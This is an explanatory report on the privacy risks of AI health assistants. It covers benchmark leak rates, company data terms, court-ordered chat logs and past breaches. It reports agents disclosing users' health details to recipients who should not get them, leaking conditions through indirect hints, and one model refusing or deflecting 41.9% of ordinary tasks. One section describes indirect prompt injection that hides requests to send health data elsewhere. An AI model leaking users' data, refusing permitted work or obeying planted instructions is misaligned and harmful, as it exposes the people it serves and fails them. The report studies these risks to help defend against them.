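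Agents that did the task well could still leak private information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of cases and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of cases overall, but it refused or deflected 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 936 tasks in 11 apps, such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. It counted a leak if at least one protected detail reached someone who should not have it. The table shows results for some of the 12 combinations of model and agent software.

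| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked, one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
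| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The same model leaked more with some software than with other software, so users cannot predict how much a product will leak just from knowing which model it uses.

These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce. Guo and colleagues reworded requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained message, and kept only tasks on which another agent had leaked information. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that caused leaks, and they advise reading their rates as a ranking of agents. The same applies to the table.

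The agents leaked information that looks sensitive less often. They leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, but credit-card details only 17.1%. They also leaked medical conditions and treatment histories less often than general personal information. Lifestyle records may therefore be more likely to leak than medical ones, because a food log or a running schedule looks more like preferences and calendar entries than a diagnosis. Guo and colleagues did not test such records.

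An agent can also reveal personal details without writing anything. *PrivacyFlow* cites a study of agents on live shopping sites that found five times as much oversharing through clicks and navigation as through text. For example, an agent that filters a shop's products by "gluten-free" reveals that dietary detail to the shop, even if the user only asked for pasta.

### Clues that give away a condition

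A message can reveal a condition without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 10 invented people and 10 sensitive attributes, including insomnia, type 1 diabetes, pregnancy and irritable bowel syndrome. Each assistant received 27 ordinary statements about a person and three records that pointed to one attribute. It then answered a routine request, such as one about a hotel or a company dinner, in which the recipient did not need to know the attribute.

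A second model read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the three records and subtracted the resulting success rate. They generated five replies per case and counted the case as a leak if any reply revealed the attribute. In the table, "private" means the researchers told the assistant not to overshare.

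| Model | Named, ordinary | Inferred, ordinary | Named, private | Inferred, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but a reader could still infer it in 16–25% of cases. The clues usually came from attempts to help. For someone with insomnia, assistants asked for blackout curtains, a room away from the lifts or no caffeine after 3 pm. For someone with diabetes, they asked for a fridge for medication. Huang and colleagues suggest that assistants ask only whether the room has a fridge, and get the user's approval if a reply could still reveal a condition.

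Deleting the diagnosis from the assistant's records made almost no difference. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 25.2% when most records named the attribute and 25.3% when none did. An assistant could likewise reveal a condition that a lifestyle record never names. If user 48213's assistant asked a conference organiser for a separate toaster, the organiser would have good reason to suspect coeliac disease.

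The researchers describe the recipient as "honest but curious", yet they instructed the second model to search for private attributes. A busy hotel clerk probably wouldn't do that, but a manager who already wonders why an employee is tired might, and would have more information about the employee than the model had.

### Whether instructions and training help

Studies disagree about whether telling an assistant to be discreet makes its replies less complete. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share only what was necessary, it leaked less but also omitted more of what the recipient needed. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions on three newer models, and both measures improved. Among attempted tasks, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the share of replies with all the required information rose by 16 to 23 percentage points.

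The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. One of Goel and Gurevych's instructions made the agent list the recipient, and what suited that recipient, before writing. This gives the agent a way to choose between details, whereas a general instruction to share less may only shorten the message. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show which factor matters most. Neither study counted hints as broadly as Huang and colleagues did, so some of the apparent improvement could come from replies that still imply a detail they no longer state.

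Goel and Gurevych also used a separate model to remove unsuitable details from finished messages. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages with all the required information also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about what the task required.

Training can reduce or increase how much personal information a model leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a training method kept a small model's leak rate on the CIMemories test below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained version. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it leak more, because it starts to offer remembered details where they do not belong. A company that updates its assistant would therefore need to retest it for leaks, even if the update had nothing to do with privacy.

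### Real chats and invented people

The two ChatGPT audits used real people's words and measured what users disclosed and what ChatGPT saved, but not whether those details later reached the wrong person. The four benchmarks that gave leak rates for messages and apps tested this with invented people. None of the six studies connected an assistant to a real person's Apple Health data, medical record or food log.

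It is hard to predict from the benchmarks how much a real lifestyle record would leak. They mostly describe a condition in a sentence or two, whereas a real record may hold thousands of heart rates and bedtimes that mean little until the assistant interprets them. An assistant that retrieves only a few relevant entries might leak less than one that receives everything. But Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5 leaked more as they added details the task did not need, and years of records contain many such details.

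The leak rates also measure different things. CIMemories reports the share of remembered details that leaked, AgentCIScope the share of tasks with a leak, and InferPriv the share of cases with a leak after five attempts. A rate of 25% in one test and 32% in another therefore does not show which assistant is safer.

### Hostile text in ordinary content

All of these leaks happened without an attacker, whereas prompt injection involves one. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same prompt, and it can confuse the two. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes indirect injection, where an attacker puts instructions into data that later becomes part of a prompt. For an AI health assistant, that data could be a web page with recipes, an email or a shared training plan. The user sees normal content, while the assistant also reads a hidden request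 to send health data elsewhere.

The attack can expose a lifestyle record only if the assistant can both read the record and send information somewhere the attacker can see. A chatbot that reads step counts but can't open links or contact anyone gives the attacker little opportunity. An always-on agent that reads health data, opens email and sends messages gives the attacker much more, even without the user's password.

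A model that resists one kind of prompt injection may not resist another. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, measures whether hostile text leads a model to give unsafe advice, such as a dangerous dose. A model could pass that test and still send the user's sleep history to a stranger. *Why Trust Your Agent?* recommends building controls into the software around the model, because the model may not recognise the hostile text. If that software asks the user to approve a message before sending it, it needs to show the recipient and the exact health details, since a request to "share your training plan" could hide both.

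## Audits of company promises and surveys of users

Outsiders can test what an assistant writes, but they cannot see when a company's staff open a health record or which conversations are used for training. For that, users depend on the documents the company publishes. Researchers can compare these documents, track how they change, and check parts of them against the data that leaves a user's browser. Users' settings also give some idea of whether they act on the information in these documents.

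### Five products in March 2026

Christakis compared the five health products launched early in the year on 16 points, using public material consulted by 22 March. Ten points describe the product, such as its launch date and the apps it connects to. The other six come from Sealed Mode, a standard for sensitive chatbot conversations that he had proposed in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). A company that met the standard would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising. It would keep memories of them separate, delete the conversations on a strict schedule, limit and log staff access, and encrypt them so that the company could not read them.

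The table summarises what he found on those six points.

| | ChatGPT Health | Claude for Healthcare | Copilot Health | Amazon Health AI | Perplexity Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on health data | No | No | No | On "abstracted patterns" | No |
| Advertising | None in Health | None in Claude | Not addressed | May recommend Amazon health products | Not addressed |
| Separate health memory | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Unclear | Yes |
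| Retention period | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Raw data fetched when needed, not kept permanently |
| Limits on staff access | "Limited authorised personnel" | Not specified | Not specified | "Strict access controls" | Not specified |
| Company can read the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christakis concludes that all five companies promise not to train on health data and keep it isolated, but his table doesn't fully support this. Claude has no health tab, and he found no sign that it keeps a separate health memory. Amazon does train on patterns in patients' questions. It says that if several patients ask about medication interactions, for example, it may use the pattern, without their names, to improve later answers. A single question about a rare combination of drugs might reveal who asked it, although a pattern drawn from thousands of questions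 would not.

The row on staff access is probably the weakest. In a shorter article about the study, Christakis describes the limits on access as vague or undocumented in four of the five products. "Strict access controls" could mean that ten doctors or a thousand contractors can open a record. A user would need to know which staff have access, why, and whether the company logs each time someone opens a record.

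If a company doesn't publish a retention period, people also cannot tell how long it will keep their data. This matters more for lifestyle records than for most data, because as models improve, they can infer more from old records. Perplexity reduces the risk by leaving the raw data with the source and fetching it for each question, but any figures included in its replies would still stay in the chat history.

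Preventing the company from reading the data is harder for an assistant than for a messaging app, because the model has to read the question to answer it. One partial solution is confidential computing, which processes data on servers designed to stop even their operator from inspecting it.

"Not specified" means that Christakis found no public information, so a company with strict but unpublished internal rules would get the same entry as one with no rules. The favourable entries are also uncertain, because none of the five companies had published a detailed security architecture or submitted to independent verification.

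### Apple, Google and other rivals

Apple's iCloud storage meets the encryption standard that all five products miss, if the user has turned on two-factor authentication. But this encryption doesn't stop OpenAI from reading the copy it receives when the user connects Apple Health to ChatGPT.

Google has built a confidential-computing system called Private AI Compute, which Christakis considers comparable to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. As of March, Google had not used it to offer a separate health space in its chatbot, Gemini, though it did limit how far Gemini could bring up health data unasked. These findings concern Gemini, not Google's Health Coach. Google let users limit storage of ordinary Gemini conversations to 3, 18 or 36 months, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). Four of the five health products had no published storage period, although they handle more sensitive data.

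Anthropic's documents describe a different approach to limiting data, in which Claude requests only the categories relevant to a question, not the whole medical record. This is a form of data minimisation, which means collecting, sending and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. For a question about sleep, Claude would have a reason to fetch bedtimes but not meals. How well this works depends on how well the model judges what is relevant, which cannot be determined from the promise alone.

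DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tells users in its privacy policy not to provide health data because its services are "not designed or intended to process" it. People still provide it. The warning may help the company in a dispute, but it does not protect symptoms they have already entered.

Christakis's main objection to the whole group is that companies offered privacy protections only as part of products for connecting medical records. Those products were limited to the US, mostly for regulatory reasons, so Europeans did not get the protections either. He argues that companies could have offered the protections everywhere first, since most people who confide in a chatbot have not connected anything. This is persuasive for Europe but less so for people OpenAI admitted from its waiting list, who could use the separate health space without connecting any records. OpenAI promised not to train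 on those conversations either.

### OpenAI's terms from January to November

This kind of comparison goes out of date quickly. Christakis credited ChatGPT Health with keeping its memories out of ordinary chats, but OpenAI dropped that separation four months later. The table tracks the main terms across OpenAI's dated documents.

| Date in 2026 | Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Default permission | Training on conversations that use the data |
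|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Only in a separate health space | User connects each source | No |
| 23 July | Any chat | ChatGPT asks each time | No, whatever the user's settings |
| 14 September | Any chat | "Allow low-risk actions", for new connections | No, whatever the user's settings |
| 19 November | Any chat | No change announced in the notice | Depends on the user's settings |

OpenAI's wording on training was inconsistent before the redesign. *What is ChatGPT Health?* (2026), OpenAI's help page for the original product, states in several answers that the company does not train its foundation models on health conversations. Another answer adds "by default", which implies that something could change this, but the page mentions no setting that would.

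After the July redesign, only early testers kept the old separation, with their earlier health chats and files moved into a project whose memories are not used outside it. The July launch was limited to people aged 18 and over, but by early November OpenAI was explaining how parents could turn Health off for a teenager's linked account, so some teenagers presumably had access by then. Turning Health off deletes the teenager's synced data but leaves their existing chats.

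The September change made "allow low-risk actions" the default permission level in ChatGPT. At this level, ChatGPT can use connected data whenever it seems relevant and asks only before sensitive actions. Users can instead choose "always ask", "allow read actions" or "allow all actions", the last of which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. OpenAI justified the change in its release notes by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time.

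That figure is weaker support than it looks. Suppose 100 people connect their records and 70 prefer not to see prompts. Under the July default, those 70 had to change a setting, and the other 30 kept the prompts by doing nothing. Under the September default, the 30 have to find the setting, or ChatGPT will use their data without asking. An unwanted prompt takes someone in the first group a few seconds, whereas someone in the second may discover that ChatGPT used their medication list to answer a question about dinner. Some of the 70 may also have chosen "always allow" simply because the prompts were annoying.

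### The November change on training

In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that used connected health data, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". The promise was still on its help page at the start of November. In its privacy notice dated 19 November, OpenAI kept the promise for synced data, but said it may train on conversations that refer to the data, and on content derived from it, if the user's settings allow. The only reason OpenAI gives in the notice is that using such conversations will help make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". OpenAI does not say whether the change covers conversations from before 19 November.

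OpenAI's promise covers synced data but not conversations about it, a difference that is easy to miss. If a user asks ChatGPT why they feel flat, the heart rates and bedtimes in their synced record are still covered, but the same figures in ChatGPT's reply are not. Nor is the user's next message, which might explain that night shifts are making them miserable.

Conversations reproduce only a small part of a record. If a user asks two questions a week and each reply repeats four figures, about 400 figures a year will appear in conversations, compared with more than six million heart-rate readings from a watch. But the model chose those 400 because they were relevant to something the user was worried about, and the user has often added an explanation, so they probably reveal more per line than anything in the synced record.

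The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) explains that the relevant setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. If a user has never changed it, conversations about connected health data, which were previously protected from training, can now be used for it like ordinary chats. In March, Christakis had taken the five launches as proof that companies no longer considered ordinary defaults good enough for health conversations, but OpenAI has since largely returned to those defaults for training.

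It is uncertain how much harm comes from training models on health conversations. A model could memorise a detail and repeat it to someone else, though OpenAI trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. People may also read some of the conversations, since the company reserves the right to review content. The training also has benefits, because a model that has learned from many confused questions about heart-rate data should explain the next reading better. OpenAI could have asked users of the health feature for separate permission to train on their conversations, which would have shown how many were willing.

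Users can opt out by turning off the setting or filing a request in OpenAI's privacy portal. Neither method applies to data OpenAI has already used. In September, users on the technology forum Hacker News reported that the setting had switched itself back on after an app update or a change of plan, while several in the EU found theirs had stayed off. The thread attracted people with complaints, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and some may have misremembered what they chose. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

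### What each control leaves in place

ChatGPT has separate controls for training, memory, deletion and permission. Some of them do less than most people would reasonably expect. The table shows what the main ones change.

| The user's action | What changes | What does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off model improvement | OpenAI stops using new conversations for training | Storage and memory, and any training already done |
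| Disconnects Apple Health | OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days | Figures repeated in past conversations |
| Deletes a conversation | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | The synced data |
| Chooses "Always ask" for Health | ChatGPT asks before using the data | OpenAI's synced copy |
| Uses a temporary chat | ChatGPT creates no memories from it | Existing memories |
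| Saves a temporary chat | It becomes an ordinary chat | Nothing from its temporary status |
| Locks a chat | It disappears from the normal history and search | Retention and training settings |

Locked chats, introduced in October, use a four-digit PIN that can keep a conversation about depression, for example, from a partner who picks up the phone. This protects against one of the most common risks. But although a locked chat looks like the most private kind, OpenAI can still store it and train on it.

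Since August, users have been able to save a temporary chat or let it draw on their memories and plugins. A saved chat becomes subject to the user's ordinary memory and training settings. Someone who chose a temporary chat to ask about a possible pregnancy could undo that choice by saving the answer.

Users have no setting that stops OpenAI from keeping some deleted chats. In *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (2026), Carter notes that the company can keep them for legal and safety reasons. In 2025, a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations on a large scale, including those that users had deleted, according to Psychiatric Times. A court can therefore require a company to keep data even if its privacy notice says it intends to delete them.

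Christakis found nothing in the five products that would let users take their health data, memories and conversations to a competitor. Dissatisfied users can still leave, but someone who had spent two years explaining their sleep to one assistant would have to start again with another. Switching therefore gets harder the longer people use a product, which leaves them less able to respond when its terms change.

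### Wearable policies and web traffic

Wearable makers have been collecting lifestyle records for much longer than chatbot companies. Paula Pizzotti, a privacy manager at a Canadian health authority, argues in an opinion article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consent to this collection is mostly symbolic. She says that devices record continuously in the background, many have no screen on which to explain anything, and the policies are long and vague. She does not say how many policies have these faults. Her point about screens is fairly weak, because the owner of a smart ring sets it up in a phone app, which has room for an explanation. Her argument about inference is stronger. An owner may agree to a policy that covers heart rate and movement without realising that a model could use them to estimate depression or detect a pregnancy.

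Researchers can partly check whether a company follows its privacy policy by recording all the data that leaves a visitor's browser and seeing who receives it. Most web pages load code from other companies, for example to count visitors or measure advertising. That code runs in the browser and can send information back to the company that wrote it.

Muhammad Jazlan and three colleagues at the University of California, Davis typed a sensitive test prompt about pregnancy into 20 popular chatbots and looked for signs of it in each chatbot's network traffic, as described in The Decision Lab's *Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Seventeen shared some user information with third parties, and three sent the text of conversations to Microsoft's tracking tools, according to Best AI Tools (2026).

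The three are much more serious than the other 14. "User information" can be as little as an identifier used to recognise a returning browser, whereas the text of a question about a pregnancy test directly reveals the user's concern. A company can send that text to a tracking service without breaking a promise not to train on it or sell it, because neither promise covers analytics. Microsoft received the text, but this does not prove that it used the text for advertising or kept it for long.

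This method detects data that leaves the user's browser, but not data that the chatbot company later passes on from its own servers. The study examined chatbots, not wearables or phone health stores. Apple Health data reaches OpenAI through the iPhone app, so a test in a web browser would not show where that data goes next. A researcher could run a similar test by giving an app an invented sleep record with an unusual value, then looking for that value in the phone's outgoing traffic.

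### What users understand and choose

Companies have good figures on how much people share. OpenAI reported in January that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare and that over 40 million people asked healthcare questions every day. In the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier, about 21% of conversations contained personal health information. The two figures are compatible because the second counts whole conversations, includes people who only gave their age or job, and comes from volunteers in four countries. These volunteers may also worry less about privacy than most people, since they were willing to give researchers their chat histories.

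Research on chatbots suggests that most users neither understand companies' data policies nor believe that companies will use their data responsibly, yet hundreds of millions of them ask health questions every week. People who care about privacy may still share health information because they don't know that a privacy setting exists, have no affordable doctor to ask, or decide that a quick answer is worth the risk.

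OpenAI's usage figures have the same problem. The company gave up the separate space because early testers mostly discussed their health outside it. The change was probably more convenient for users, since someone planning a meal is unlikely to open another part of the app to mention an allergy. But the testers' behaviour does not show whether they wanted health memories to carry over into their other chats, which OpenAI could have found out by asking them. They may have assumed that ChatGPT protected health information wherever they typed it, or not thought about it at all.

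To learn whether concern predicts behaviour, researchers would need to measure both in the same people. They could ask a representative group how worried they are and what they think protects their data, then check, with permission, which settings they use and what they have connected to the assistant. Both steps are needed because people may misremember their settings, and the settings alone don't show whether someone chose them or never opened the menu. The results would also date quickly, since ChatGPT's terms in November were different from those in July.

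The November change makes it particularly hard to treat users' settings as consent. Someone who connected their records in July and left model improvement on may have fully understood the terms. At the time, the setting did not affect conversations that used connected health data, so those conversations gave them no reason to turn it off. Four months later, leaving the setting on allowed OpenAI to train on those conversations. OpenAI's notice says only that the company "may" contact users about material changes, so some of them may not know that the setting's effect has changed.

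## Recorded breaches, disclosures and misuse

Most documented misuse of lifestyle records involves period trackers, therapy services and fitness apps that predate AI health assistants. In the clearest cases, the app sent people's answers with an identifier that the recipient could already match to a person, so the recipient did not need a linkage attack or a predictive model.

### Flo Health and Meta

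Flo is an app for tracking periods, ovulation and pregnancy. From November 2016 to February 2019 it contained software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies for tasks such as counting how many people use a feature. In the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described what Meta's SDK collected. He relied largely on tests by Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who testified for the users.

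New Flo users had to fill in a survey that first asked whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle. When a user tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded the question under a name such as "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" and the answer under a label such as "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT". It then called Meta's code, which sent both to Meta's servers without showing the user anything.

When the Flo app asked for the date of a woman's last period, the SDK sent Meta only whether she knew it. But Flo then calculated where she was in her cycle, and the SDK sent that too, for example as day 16 and "after fertility window". The data contained no names, but the SDK also sent her age and device identifiers so that Meta could match the data to her Facebook profile if she had one.

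The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2019 that Flo, a period-tracking app, had shared users' data. In 2021 Flo settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and had to tell users how it had shared their data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Period-Tracking App Flo Settles Data Sharing Class Action*. Users also sued Flo, Meta, Google and Flurry, an analytics firm. All except Meta settled, and they deny wrongdoing.

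In the Flo Health privacy trial, Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company had never received confidential communications from the women who used the Flo period-tracking app (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Denies Tracking Menstrual Data in Flo Health Privacy Trial* (2025)). In August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded these communications without consent, in breach of a California privacy law. Judge Donato refused to overturn the verdict in September.

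Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry $3.5 million (Claims Journal, 2025). On 29 October 2026, Donato said he would give final approval to the settlements, though he cut the lawyers' fees (Law360, *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*). The class has roughly 12 million members (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod*, 2026), so if all had claimed, each would have received about $5 before fees. Many people never file a claim, so those who did will probably get more.

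Meta could owe far more, because up to 1.6 million Californians might claim against it, as the users' lawyer estimated in Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). Californian law allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of them would come to $8 billion. Meta was preparing an appeal in September 2025, and in March 2026 it still faced possible damages in the billions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo Privacy Plaintiffs Want Meta's Help Contacting Class* (2026).

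The verdict concerns how Meta obtained the data. The jury did not have to decide whether any particular woman saw an advertisement or suffered some other consequence as a result.

Flo's data may soon reach an AI health assistant openly. In October 2026, about two weeks before the settlement hearing, Google announced a partnership to bring Flo into its Google Health app. Google told TechRadar that it asks users for consent when they set up the coach (*'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*). That would be a clear improvement on sharing data through hidden code, although a user who agrees still gives another company a copy of her cycle data.

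### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom

The FTC has brought similar cases against other health services. All four companies in the table settled, so the FTC's allegations never went to trial.

| Company | Data the FTC said it shared | Main recipients | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx (drug discounts) | Medications and health conditions, with contact details or device identifiers | Facebook, Google, Criteo | $1.5 million penalty (2023) |
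| BetterHelp (online therapy) | Email addresses, and whether people had been in therapy before | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo, Pinterest | $7.8 million for refunds (2023) |
| Premom (ovulation tracking) | Fertility and pregnancy data, location and device identifiers | Google, AppsFlyer and two Chinese analytics firms | $200,000 to the FTC and local governments (2023) |
| Cerebral (online mental health care) | Contact details, medical histories and prescriptions | Snapchat, TikTok and others | More than $7 million (2024) |

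GoodRx later agreed to pay another $25 million to settle a class action by its users. BetterHelp customers began to receive refunds in 2024.

Some companies deliberately shared data to target advertising. According to the FTC, GoodRx made lists of customers who had bought particular drugs, such as blood pressure medication, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health advertisements. BetterHelp gave Facebook the addresses of people who had previously been in therapy and asked it to find similar people to advertise to.

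BetterHelp hashed the email addresses before sending them to Facebook, which means that software turned each one into a fixed string of characters. This form of pseudonymisation would make the list hard for a thief to read, but it did not stop Facebook, which was going to use the data, from identifying people. The same address produces the same string whenever it is hashed in the same way, so Facebook could hash its own users' addresses and look for matches.

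Journalists and researchers drew attention to GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom in 2020, partly by recording the data that the apps and websites sent. Such recordings miss the lists that a company uploads from its own servers. The FTC, which acted three years later, could describe those lists because it had the power to demand internal documents.

In a larger case that is still open, a federal judge in California has certified four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites (Law360, *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*). Certification lets them sue as groups but does not establish that the allegations are true.

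### Breaches of trackers, diet apps and therapy services

In March 2018, Under Armour, which then owned MyFitnessPal, announced that an intruder had taken data from about 150 million accounts, the largest known breach of a diet app. The company listed usernames, email addresses and hashed passwords, and hardly any information about diet was exposed. The data went on sale online the following year. A thief who cracked a password could have opened that user's food log, but there is no public evidence of how often this happened.

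In 2021, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database of about 61 million records belonging to GetHealth, a company that combines data from many wearables and health apps. The records included names, dates of birth, weight, height and location, and many seemed to come from Fitbit and Apple's health software. GetHealth secured the database after Fowler reported it, but nobody has established whether anyone else copied it first. Most of the people affected had probably never heard of GetHealth, which makes the exposure the closest precedent for a leak at one of the intermediaries that now connect records to AI health assistants.

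In 2023, Cerebral reported a breach affecting about 3.1 million people. The company's own tracking tools, not a hacker, had sent out the data, which in some cases included answers to mental health questionnaires.

The worst documented harm comes from stolen therapy notes. A hacker took the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and tried to blackmail the company in 2020. When it did not pay, he demanded a few hundred euros from individual patients and published notes of their sessions. A Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki in 2024 and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison, and he appealed. Vastaamo was a healthcare provider, not an app, and its files described trauma and affairs in words that anyone could understand. Mood scores alone would be much less useful to a blackmailer, but a year of conversations explaining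 them to an assistant would be closer to therapy notes.

### Trackers as evidence in criminal trials

Police and prosecutors have used tracker data in several murder cases. In Connecticut, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, at their home in December 2015. Her Fitbit recorded her moving for about an hour after the time he gave for the shooting, covering more than 1,200 feet. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 65 years. The state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2025.

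In England, prosecutors used a Garmin watch to show that Mark Fellows had scouted a route near Paul Massey's home weeks before Massey was murdered in 2015. A photograph from a 10-kilometre race showed Fellows wearing the watch. A jury convicted him in 2019 of that murder and another.

In a third case, police in San Jose, California, charged Anthony Aiello with murdering his stepdaughter, Karen Navarra, in 2018. They said her Fitbit had recorded her heart rate rising sharply and then stopping while his car was outside. Aiello denied the charge and died in custody before trial, so the allegation remains unproven.

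In these cases, the police knew whose device they were examining. They can also start with a place and find out who was there. In 2019, police in Gainesville, Florida, asked Google for data on phones that had been near a burgled house. Google's practice was to supply such records without names first, then identify the account if the police pursued it. One phone had passed the house three times within an hour. It belonged to Zachary McCoy, who was using an exercise app to record his bicycle ride around the neighbourhood. Google told him that police wanted his account data, his lawyer went to court, and the police dropped him as a suspect. NBC News reported the case in 2020.

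McCoy's ride shows that an innocent routine can look suspicious to someone who sees only a few rows of a record. It also shows that leaving a person's name off the record gives little protection against an authority that can order the company to supply it.

No well-documented conviction has relied on data from a period tracker, although many people have feared that prosecutors would use it as evidence since the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022. In a Nebraska case, police obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and daughter discussed abortion pills, and both women pleaded guilty in 2023. Conversations with a health assistant would resemble those messages, which prosecutors may prefer because they are easier to interpret than a record of a late period.

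### The order for millions of ChatGPT logs

Courts can also obtain the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a case. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. OpenAI offered to search for ChatGPT conversations involving those publishers, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce 20 million logs. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

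*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists three protections that Wang relied on. OpenAI would hand over only 20 million of its tens of billions of logs, it would de-identify them first, and a protective order would restrict how the lawyers could use them.

The first protection makes it unlikely that any one conversation is in the sample. If there were 20 billion logs and OpenAI picked 20 million at random, each had a one in 1,000 chance. Someone with 1,000 conversations would still have a 63% chance that at least one was included:

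1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With more than 20 billion logs, the chance would be lower.

The sample probably contains a lot of health information. As a rough guide only, if it resembled the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier, about 4.2 million of the conversations would contain some personal health information, and about 340,000 would disclose a stigmatised condition.

De-identification is probably the weakest of the three protections, as the experiments with masked interviews suggest. The protective order matters more, because it forbids the people who hold the logs from using them for other purposes. No public report describes anyone trying to identify a user from the logs, and a law firm that did so would take a serious risk for little benefit.

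In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million ChatGPT output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The news organisations later accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked for sanctions (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Deleting logs protects users but can look like destroying evidence. As of November, Stein had not yet ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

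In another case, a US federal judge ordered the release of one person's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, as The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported in December. The records were linked to the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential in lawsuits in California. De-identification offers no protection when the court already knows whose records it wants. Neither order targeted lifestyle records, but a conversation that quotes someone's sleep or heart rate is also a chat log and could be disclosed in the same way.

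### Strava and other exercise maps

In November 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and rides, published a world map of its users' combined activity, without names. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that it revealed military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. Individual runners were hard to pick out in cities, where thousands of people used the app, but in a desert where almost nobody else used it, a bright loop was probably soldiers jogging around the inside of a fence. Later in 2018 the US Defense Department restricted the use of location-tracking devices in operational areas, and Strava stopped showing routes with very little activity.

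In 2018 the news site De Correspondent and the investigative group Bellingcat used the sports-watch maker Polar's public map to look up people who had exercised at military and intelligence sites. They then followed the same accounts to runs that began at home. They could find names and addresses for about 6,500 people.

In 2022 the Israeli group FakeReporter described a way around some users' privacy settings on Strava. Someone had uploaded fake runs inside Israeli bases and marked parts of them as segments, which are short routes where users compare times. Strava then listed real people who had run the same segments, exposing about 100 of them.

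In 2024 Le Monde used public Strava profiles to identify bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents. The newspaper could use the bodyguards' running routes to work out where the leaders would be staying.

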